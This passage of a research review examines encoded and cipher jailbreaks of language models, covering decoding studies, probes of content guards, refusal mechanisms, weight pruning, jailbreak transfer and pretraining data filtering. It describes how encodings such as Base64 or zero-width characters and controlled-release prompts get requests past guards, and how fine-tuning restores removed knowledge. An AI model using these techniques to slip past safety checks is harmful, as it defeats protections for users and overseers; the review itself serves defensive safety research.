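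Two results for GPT-4o show how much test conditions matter. Handa and colleagues reported a 40% success rate for word reversal alone. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of 50-request subset of AdvBench and included word reversal among their 11 older encodings, but all 11 together succeeded on only 18% of requests. The priming sentences, the human check or both could account for the difference. Huang and colleagues had found that using a language model as the only judge produced many false positives, and Handa and colleagues relied mainly on such a judge. False positives may also explain how Gemini 1.5 Flash could decode only 8% of word-reversed requests but was counted as answering 66% of them, although Handa and colleagues attribute this to partial decoding.

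The two teams may also have tested different versions of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues used the August 2024 release, which they describe as having stronger safety tuning than earlier ones. They note that an automated attack in ordinary language reportedly succeeded 94% of the time on an early release, compared with 34% in their own test. Differences in how success was judged may account for some of that drop. If most of the drop is real, later safety work changed GPT-4o's robustness by more than many of the gaps between different developers' models, and results reported only for "GPT-4o" omit which release was tested, which could decide the outcome.

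## Decoding tests: do models learn encodings from their training text?

A quality filter that removes encoded text from the pretraining corpus could make a model resist encoded prompts only by leaving it unable to read them. Researchers can test reading ability separately from refusal by asking models to decode harmless sentences. If the filtering explanation is right, models should read an encoding well only when their training text contained a fair amount of it, and a helpful prompt should not make up for too little exposure in training.

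### Common and rare letter shifts

Handa and colleagues found that models decode common ciphers better than novel ones, but the novel ones may just be harder. Letter shifts largely avoid this problem because a person who can undo one of the 25 possible shifts can undo them all. People use some shifts much more than others, though. Web forums use ROT13 to hide puzzle hints, explainers often pick a shift of 1 because it is the simplest, and a shift of 3 is popular because Julius Caesar used it.

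In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used each shift to encode 100 sentences from an online news service, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Every prompt named the shift and included a worked example. The table gives the share of sentences each model decoded correctly.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% |
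| 13 (ROT13) | 21% | 51% |
| Any other | 0% | under 3% |

GPT-4 did well on shifts of 1 and 3 and failed almost completely on 2. The frequency of each shift in web text can explain this difference. In C4, a public corpus of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13, and a shift of 13 (ROT13) is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain the difference, and neither can fragmented tokens, because every shift breaks words into unfamiliar pieces.

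McCoy and colleagues found the same link outside ciphers. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. Ascending and descending order are mentioned at similar rates, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order.

The frequency evidence is indirect. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues used C4 as a substitute, and they counted documents that mention a shift rather than passages encoded with one. They tried searching for encoded versions of common words, but too many of these also appear in ordinary text. For example, shifting "stop" back by one letter gives "rsno", which appears in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They also left out instruction training, where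 the most common shifts could be the same as on the web.

How often a shift appears in C4 doesn't fully predict how well GPT-4 decodes it, either. ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents than C4 does, since ROT13 appears mostly in forums and the other two shifts mostly in explanatory writing. A quality filter that discarded forum posts full of apparent gibberish but kept well-written explanations could produce this pattern, though there is no evidence that OpenAI used one.

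*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later, peer-reviewed version of the work, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on all shifts, though Llama 3 did slightly better at a shift of 13. Claude 3 also did best at 13, but it decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that by early 2024 one developer's model had learned something closer to the general rule and depended less on having seen a particular shift.

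It is harder to say how much exposure a model needs. Pig Latin, which moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds a syllable, offers a rough clue because it has several variants. In the Pile, another large public corpus, McCoy and colleagues found only 148 mentions of Pig Latin that made the variant clear. GPT-4's accuracy in translating English into Pig Latin still tracked those small counts, falling from 42% for the most common variant to 23% for a rare one. The variant's frequency had much less effect on translation back into English, possibly because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. A model must be able to read an encoded request before it can act on it, so a filter might have to be very thorough to prevent this. However, the variants are nearly identical, so text in one also teaches a model most of what it needs for the others.

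### Guessing the likely sentence

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on which sentence was encoded. It decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences in ROT13 but only 13% of sentences with odd words in a scrambled order. A program that reversed the shift letter by letter would score the same on both.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The model has to find the sentence that is most probable given the encoded text, and

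P(sentence | encoded text) ∝ P(encoded text | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the encoded text, and the second measures how likely people are to write that sentence. For a known cipher, the fit should be 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has only partly learned the cipher gives some weight to wrong candidates, so a common sentence can score higher than the correct one.

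GPT-4 misread a ROT13 sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", decoding "chanted" ("punagrq") as "changed" ("punatrq"). A model can make this mistake if it weighs how well a word fits the ciphertext against how likely the word is in the sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chanted" has a fit of 0.6 and "changed" a fit of 0.1, but "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives 0.6 for "chanted" and 2.0 for "changed", so the model writes "changed". With a shift of 10, which it could barely decode, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

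Handa and colleagues found a similar dependence. When they replaced the characters of their test sentences with random ones, the decoding rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by an average of 22.75 percentage points across ten ciphers. Both results suggest that these models partly guessed the messages from their knowledge of English, which no filter would remove. That knowledge can fill gaps when a model has learned an encoding poorly, but it can also lead the model to produce a fluent sentence that differs from the original message.

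There is also some evidence that GPT-4 memorised ROT13 word by word. It correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into ROT13 and 11% of unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered the encoded forms of words it had seen, without learning a rule that works for any word. Filtering the pretraining data could prevent this kind of memorisation.

### What reasoning changes

The same team repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. Accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, but the model's worst result was close to GPT-4's best.

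The rarity of a cipher also mattered less for o1. On likely sentences, it decoded a shift of 12 about as well as ROT13, even though ROT13 is over 100 times as common on the web. On less likely sentences, it did worse with the shift of 12 than with ROT13. The rarer shift also took far more "thinking tokens", the hidden text o1 produces while working towards an answer. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces but does not remove the dependence on frequency.

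Models without this training can get part of the benefit by writing out their steps. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue", which uses a shift of 6, as "good deeds bring joy" by listing what each letter maps to. With a string that decodes to nonsense, it listed the steps correctly but gave the wrong answer. In the same tests, Qwen2.5-32B decoded no strings exactly at a shift of 12 and got more than 80% of characters wrong.

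*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reduces the task to decoding a single shifted word, to separate memory from reasoning. According to McCoy and colleagues, it showed that a model's output stays biased towards probable text even when the model reasons step by step. GPT-4o's failure on the nonsense string fits that finding, but it is only one example.

### Ciphers that no corpus contains

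Yuan and colleagues concluded in their CipherChat paper that models rely mainly on what they learned about character-level ciphers in pretraining. They built new ciphers from random letter mappings and from substitutions of Chinese characters, and reported that these "cannot work" even with more than ten worked examples in the prompt. They made an exception for ciphers that swap whole words, which other researchers had already used successfully.

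Their claim was a fair description of the models of 2023, if slightly too strong. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode sentences by replacing each letter with the one to its right on the keyboard. It never produced a fully correct sentence, and its median output was 18 character edits away from the right one. When the prompt listed the replacement for every letter, GPT-4 got 12% of sentences exactly right and the median distance fell to 4. It could use a mapping from the prompt, but too unreliably to hold a conversation in the encoding.

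Later models did much better. GPT-4o decoded 42% of requests in a character-level cipher that Handa and colleagues invented, and bijection learning worked because models from 2024 could learn random codes from the prompt. Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that recent commercial models can communicate using a letter mapping given only in the prompt, while older ones such as GPT-4 produced gibberish.

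*ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tests for learning from context in a more controlled way. It rewrites the inputs of ordinary language tasks with either a hidden substitution cipher or an irreversible substitution. A model that was not working out the cipher should do equally badly on both. Six models on four datasets did slightly but consistently better with the reversible cipher, and an analysis of the models' internals found signs that they were decoding the text.

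Maskey and colleagues still concluded in 2025 that models decode only encoding methods that occur in pretraining corpora, because the five models they tested could read some simple, familiar ciphers but struggled with everything harder. However, the harder ciphers were both rarer and more complicated, so the result doesn't show whether the models struggled because of lack of exposure or because of difficulty.

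Models still struggle to work out an unfamiliar cipher with little help. In *CipherBank* (2025), the leading models of early 2025, including reasoning models, reached a score of only 45.14 on classical ciphers that human codebreakers can solve. *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 enciphered text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French and asked it to identify the language and the cipher before decoding. The model consistently guessed English, and its decoded text had a BLEU score below 5 out of 100, close to random. This weakness offers little protection against encoded requests, because the sender knows the cipher and can tell the model how it works.

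### What a filter could have changed

A model's score on rare shifts gives a rough estimate of how well it would read ROT13 if a filter had removed most examples of ROT13 from its training text. On likely sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% on ROT13 and under 3% on rare shifts, so a thorough filter might have removed nearly all of its ability to read ROT13. For o1, the two scores were about equal, so a filter would mostly have made it think for longer. The estimate assumes that shifts mentioned more often also have more text written in them, and that the filter would remove explanations of ROT13 as well as examples.

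Explanations of encodings are difficult to filter out because an article on Caesar's cipher, for example, is mostly good English prose. To keep a model from learning an encoding, a developer would probably have to filter text by subject, as a knowledge filter does, as well as removing noisy text.

Published filtering rules remove some encoded material by accident. *Common Corpus* (2025), an openly licensed pretraining collection, filters its code portion of about 283 billion tokens to discard uninformative data. It drops files including images made up mostly of encoded shapes, data formats such as CSV and JSON, and files in which at least 75% of the characters are digits. The digit rule would remove a file of text written as binary numbers, but Base64 is mostly letters and ROT13 doesn't change the number of digits. A filter like this could therefore reduce a model's ability to decode one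 encoding with almost no effect on another.

Training one model on a corpus that includes encoded text and another on the same corpus with that text removed, then comparing how well they decode, would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published this experiment. In the closest controlled experiment, *Crypto-LLM*, Kobashi, Uchiyama and colleagues (2025) trained a 551-million-parameter model on about 7.5 billion tokens of enciphered text, then 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, and compared it with a model trained only on plain text. They wanted to keep private information out of the model, so they measured its performance on ordinary tasks and how much sensitive data it leaked. Their results don't show whether removing the small amount of encoded text in a normal corpus would stop a model from reading Base64.

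Without that experiment, the evidence for this route is correlational, and the correlations are strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but weaker for later models. Filtering may have contributed to differences between developers' models in 2023, when a model's ability to read a cipher could depend on how popular that cipher was on the web. Filtering is a poor explanation for robustness in models that can apply a decoding rule given in the prompt.

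### Why failing to decode is different from refusing

A model that cannot read an encoding is less useful to programmers, who have ordinary reasons to ask about encoded text. Being unable to read the encoding also does not teach the model anything about harm.

A model that fails a decoding test can also succeed when given a more explicit prompt or more time to reason, without any change to its training data. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and stress that their results show which tasks are harder for a model, not which are impossible.

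Inability to decode is a defect in a content guard. The base models behind two public guards produced almost no correct decodings of Base64 or ROT13, although Zhang and colleagues treat most of their decoding results as unmeasured rather than as proof of failure.

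## Measurements inside models and content guards

When a content guard allows an encoded request, it may or may not have been able to decode it. Researchers can't find out by asking the guard to write out the decoded message, because a guard such as Llama Guard only outputs verdicts. They instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

Their usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. If a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the activations differ in some way between the two groups. Showing that this difference reflects the meaning of the message takes more work.

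### A probe fitted on plain text

Zhang and colleagues probed two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and its 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Without this matching, a probe could separate the two groups by topic and appear to detect harm.

They wrote every request in 19 encodings. Twelve were ciphers or computer encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code. Two reversed the order of the words or characters, and five changed only the surface of the text, for instance by using look-alike letters or inserting invisible zero-width characters. A short introductory sentence named the encoding. The measurement had four steps:

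1. Run the guard on the 200 plain-English requests and record its activations at each of 32 layers, at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.
2. At each of these 64 places, fit a logistic regression that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
3. Run the guard on the encoded requests and apply the same probes without refitting them.
4. Take the guard's verdict from the same run by comparing the scores it gives to "safe" and "unsafe".

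The probe stays fixed in step 3 because a probe refitted on encoded text could use any difference between the two sets of strings, even if the guard had decoded nothing. A probe fitted on plain English should work on encoded text only if the guard's activations for plain and encoded text have something in common.

Zhang and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They counted a request as decoded if its score exceeded those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. A harmful request therefore has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it was decoded and whether the guard flagged it.

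| | Guard blocks the request | Guard returns "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harmful content | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked |
| Probe detects none | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

A guard that blocked many requests without decoding them would be reacting to how encoded text looks. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate label, "unmeasured", for encodings on which they could not trust the probe, and most encodings received it.

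### How the controls removed most of the findings

Researchers usually check a probe by shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and testing whether the real labels give a better score than the shuffled ones. By this test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard. The guards blocked almost nothing in most of those encodings, so it looked as if they were decoding many ciphers but letting the harmful content through.

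Most of these results must be false if the guards inherited the limits of the general-purpose models behind them. Zhang and colleagues asked those models to decode the same messages. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the messages in 12 of the encodings, and Mistral 7B decoded none in 14. If the guards have the same limits, at most seven of the 17 results and five of the 12 could be real. The table shows how many encodings remained after each control.

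| Test the probe had to pass | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling only among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also beating a minimum set by undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Also working on requests not used to fit the probe | 3 | 4 |

Length accounts for the largest drop. The harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. Longer requests produce longer encoded strings, so a probe sensitive to length can score well on a cipher the guard can't decode. Shuffling labels only among requests of similar length removes this advantage.

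Some false results remained after the length control. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probe's performance on encodings that the underlying model could not decode, where there should be no content to find. They set the minimum AUROC at the mean for those encodings plus two standard deviations. This removed the study's most striking result, in which Llama Guard 3 seemed to decode 77 of 100 harmful requests written in a Caesar shift but blocked none. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode any messages in that cipher.

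The probe could also score well by matching encoded requests to their plain versions, without measuring harm in general, because Zhang and colleagues had fitted it on plain versions of the same 200 requests. To prevent this, they fitted the probe on half of the plain requests, tested it on encoded versions of the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. On Llama Guard 3, the AUROC for text in fullwidth characters (the wide letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese) fell to 0.706, just below the minimum of 0.707, so Zhang and colleagues moved that encoding to the unmeasured group.

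A guard can match an encoded request to its plain version only if it preserves something of the original. The memory effect was therefore close to zero on the undecodable ciphers and large on the surface changes, so the minimum set by undecodable encodings could not have revealed it.

The guard's verdicts also needed a control, because each encoded prompt includes a sentence announcing the encoding, which might itself trigger a block. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests written with combining marks, which are accents attached to ordinary letters, and seemed to decode but pass another 56. It also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-English requests that included the same sentence. Because WildGuard blocked the harmless requests more often than the harmful ones, its blocks were not clear evidence that it acted on the decoded content, so Zhang and colleagues excluded this result too.

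### What survived

Three encodings passed every control on both guards: look-alike letters, zero-width characters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treat reversed word order as a check on the method, since it leaves every word intact. With zero-width characters, Llama Guard 3 decoded but did not block 8 of 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard did the same with 7. These figures had been 17 and 23 before the control for memory. With look-alike letters, the figures were 3 and 4, and the range across random splits included zero.

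Zhang and colleagues regard the zero-width figures as lower bounds, because a probe tested on new requests tends to miss some that the guard did decode. But WildGuard's figure may be too high. The threshold for "decoded" was set so that a quarter of harmless requests score above it. WildGuard let through 29 harmful zero-width requests, and about seven of them would have counted as decoded even if the probe had scored them no higher than harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 let through 17, of which about four would have counted by chance, so its figure of 8 is somewhat better evidence that the guard had recovered harmful content and passed it anyway.

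The genuine ciphers remain unmeasured. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of these ciphers, and both blocked none in Base64. The simplest explanation is that the guards could not read the messages, since the underlying models decoded them so badly. Zhang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the guard might represent the content in a form that a linear probe at a single layer and position can't detect.

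Guards can fail because they cannot read a prompt. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, begin *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* with a proof that no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. They then constructed prompts that the target model could decipher but a smaller filter could not, and these defeated four commercial systems and 14 open guards.

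The guards showed little sign of blocking text merely because it looked encoded, but the evidence is weak. On the encodings that passed the controls, at most 1 request in 100 was classed as "blocked without decoding". That count used a more generous threshold and a probe without the memory control. With the control and the stricter threshold, it rose to between 7 and 26.

The two guards also differed on fullwidth text, where Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. Someone testing two chatbots, each protected by a different one of these guards, could see a gap as large as any reported between developers and attribute it to the chat models. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the guards differ because of their underlying models, their safety data or their training objectives.

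### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the system uses it. For example, the guards' activations also carried information about the length of a request, but length didn't necessarily determine the verdicts. "Decoded but not blocked" could therefore describe a guard whose decision rule didn't use content available to it, or one in which the content never reached the part of the network that produces the verdict. Researchers would have to remove the relevant pattern from the activations and see whether the verdict changed to distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues name this as the next experiment.

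In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction (a weighted combination of activation values) controls refusal in each of several open chat models. Removing this direction made the models comply with requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhang and colleagues describe this work as locating harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it, so they placed their own probes at those two positions. If the representations are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

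A jailbreak could also act earlier, by weakening the model's representation of harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied how activations change under many types of jailbreak. A post about the work, *jailbreak steering generalization*, reports that effective jailbreaks usually reduced a harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. One attack, which asks for the request as an encyclopaedia article, worked well while reducing the signal much less. So a model that has decoded a request can fail in at least two ways, by representing the harm too weakly or by representing it and complying anyway, and "safety training did not carry over" describes both.

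### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, published in April 2026, goes further by deleting parts of the model itself. The researchers first disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to harmful requests in plain English. For each weight w, they then calculated

score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly minus this score, so a strongly negative score marks a weight whose removal makes the harmful answer less likely. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

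Removing 5 to 10 weights per million greatly reduced harmful answers while leaving most other abilities nearly intact. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers on unrelated subjects such as hate speech, so the model seems to rely partly on the same weights for different types of harm.

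The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Retraining them on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that most of the underlying knowledge remained. Pruning impairs the production of harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in place, whereas a knowledge filter is meant to keep the model from learning it.

The researchers also tested whether pruning based on plain-English data would protect against encoded requests. They excluded models that could not decode the encoding, which left only a Base64 test of two Qwen models, with 150 requests. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 to 1. The English column gives the unpruned model's score with no attack, taken from the control condition of a separate translation test.

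| Model | English, unpruned | Base64, unpruned | Base64, pruned | Base64 replies above 0.3, unpruned | Base64 replies above 0.3, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.016 | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.027 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

Pruning reduced the Base64 scores by 88% and 76%. This is consistent with a model using the same components to answer decoded and plain requests, with the encoding affecting only whether a request reaches them. But the pruned models also refused more often, and pruning might have made them worse at Base64. Either change would also lower the scores. Base64 was a weak attack to begin with. For the larger model, the difference between 0.095 and 0.112 is smaller than the variation between runs.

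The researchers found it harder to remove harmful answers without damaging other abilities in models that had only been pretrained. They also followed one open model, OLMo 3 7B, through successive stages of training. They could impair its harmful answers, beyond triggering refusals, only from the stage at which it learned to prefer aligned responses to misaligned ones. This supports the view that later training strongly affects how readily a model complies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the later versions had also had more training overall, and the researchers did not vary the pretraining data.

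### Why the same jailbreak works on different models

The standard explanation, called mismatched generalisation, is that a model answers an encoded request because its safety training didn't cover that form of text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this explanation is incomplete. They observed that a jailbreak made for one model often works on another, and they attribute this to a deeper flaw that similar models share in how they represent text.

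They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average score of its ten replies, and its success as the highest score. The two measures can differ widely, since nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across its ten replies.

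To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 10,000 ordinary prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is the number of pairs the models have in common divided by the number found in either. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend on refusal. For highly similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. Results for less similar models varied, and the relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

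This correlation could also arise because similar models may come from the same developer and share safety data as well as representations. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family on 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked more often on the teacher. The teacher had not changed, so the student must have become vulnerable to jailbreaks more like those that work on the teacher.

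The experiment is good evidence that models can come to share weaknesses without sharing safety data, but weaker evidence that shared representations are the cause, since imitation also changes a model's style and habits of response. The abstract of the revised paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), describes the effect of increased similarity on transfer as causal, while the ICLR 2026 abstract uses "systematically" instead of "causally". The more cautious wording seems right, given that the experiment used only three pairs of models.

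Other studies disagree on whether different jailbreaks have a common cause. Each type of jailbreak shifts a model's activations in a characteristic direction, and *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports that these directions are fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Steering a model away from one type of jailbreak also reduced the success of others, including attacks from both of Wei and colleagues' categories. But *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* found that probes fitted on 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods accurately predicted which attempts would succeed but did poorly on methods left out of the fitting, which suggests that different attacks depend on different features.

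*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks that directly alter a language model's internal representations worked on the model they were built for but did not transfer to others. Attacks made through the input did transfer between models that handle both images and text. The paper also proves this difference for a simple case in which two networks turn the same inputs into the same outputs through different representations. An encoded prompt is an ordinary input, so it could work on two models because they learned similar behaviour from similar text, even if their internal representations differed.

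The revised version of the paper by Angell and colleagues limits its claim for encoded prompts. It reports that role-play jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers, and interprets this as a sign that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation is that many of the models could not read the ciphers. The 20 models included some very small ones, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, which could not decode Base64 in the pruning study. A Base64 prompt that works on a large model can't transfer to a model that can't decode it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure transfer only among models that can decode the cipher.

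Mismatched generalisation already predicts this pattern, because it holds that an attack works only if the model can decode the message and its safety training does not cover it. It remains the better explanation for ciphers, while shared representations may explain much of the transfer of ordinary-language attacks between models. The two explanations are compatible, because models with similar representations could have similar gaps in their safety training.

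If shared representations matter, pretraining data could influence which jailbreaks work, because a model forms many of its representations during pretraining. But in the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, changing the data had little more effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating pretraining with a different random seed, which suggests that the data's influence is limited.

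## Pretraining experiments that remove hazardous knowledge

To measure what knowledge filtering does to a model, researchers pretrain one model on the full corpus and another on a filtered copy.

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments of this kind. Their reported results include no tests with encoded prompts, so any conclusions about encoded jailbreaks must be inferred from how much the filtered models know.

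### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens for *Deep Ignorance*, their study of filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. Half of the last 50 billion also came from web pages, and the rest came mostly from scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of instructions with answers.

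The filter starts with a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the sensitive topics, and after further checks the team kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of biology in general. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the web stage and 9.36% in the final stage.

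The "strong" filter discards everything the blocklist flags. The "weak" filter does the same in the web stage, but in the final stage it passes flagged documents to a small classifier and keeps those labeled harmless. This cuts the share of documents removed in the final stage to 4.96%. Even using the classifier throughout would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The blocklist removes a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these false positives because a model might learn from the few sensitive documents that a more selective filter would miss.

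### How much the filtered models knew

The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but related to dangerous biology. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

Many of the questions contain clues to the answer. For example, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other language models the options without the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three still got right. They call the remaining 868 the robust subset. They also ran a "cloze" test, in which the model is not shown the options together. For each answer, they calculated the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question and adjusted for length, then counted the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice.

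| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, questions with giveaways | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust subset | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the robust subset, the unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above chance, while the filtered models scored 9.7 and 8.9 points above, so filtering removed about half of the margin. The two filtered models differed by only seven questions, which is too few to show that the weak filter works better. On the cloze test, both filtered models scored about the same as blind guessing.

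It is unclear what explains the remaining nine or so points on the robust subset. The models may have learned some of the hazardous material from documents the filter missed, worked out answers from ordinary biology, or used giveaways that the three screening models didn't find. The cloze results suggest that the models retained little precise recall.

A filtered model could also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model with too little training on the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the same blocklist. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. Missing subject knowledge is therefore the better explanation for the filtered model's lower score.

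These models had no instruction training or refusal training, so the test measured their knowledge without learned refusals lowering the scores. There was also no safety training for a jailbreak to get around. The paper's only jailbreak tests are in an appendix and use smaller models, whose training data another team had filtered to remove toxic and harmful text.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who can download a model's weights can continue its training. O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by training their models on the sensitive papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. They also tried latent-space attacks, which alter the activations directly.

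The filtered models were the most resistant in every case except a latent-space attack scored by multiple choice. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred training steps. Circuit breaking wore off even when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, while the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions stayed the same.

Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the evidence. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not much training in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. The researchers think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, and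 point out that the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with incorrect details and mixed the altered versions into the final stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests the false papers raised the models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing.

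### When the prompt contains the information

To test whether filtered models could use information in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. As the researchers intended, the models had kept their general ability to read scientific English and extract a fact from it.

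Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, so the two methods protect against different attacks. None of the defences, alone or combined, stopped attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This matters most for models with search tools, which can put the missing text into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable when the harmful step is finding a fact, but weaker when the user needs help understanding or applying what the search returns. The open-book results suggest that a filtered model can give some of that help.

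### Anthropic's 33% reduction

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They took the filtered corpus from a larger pool of documents so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

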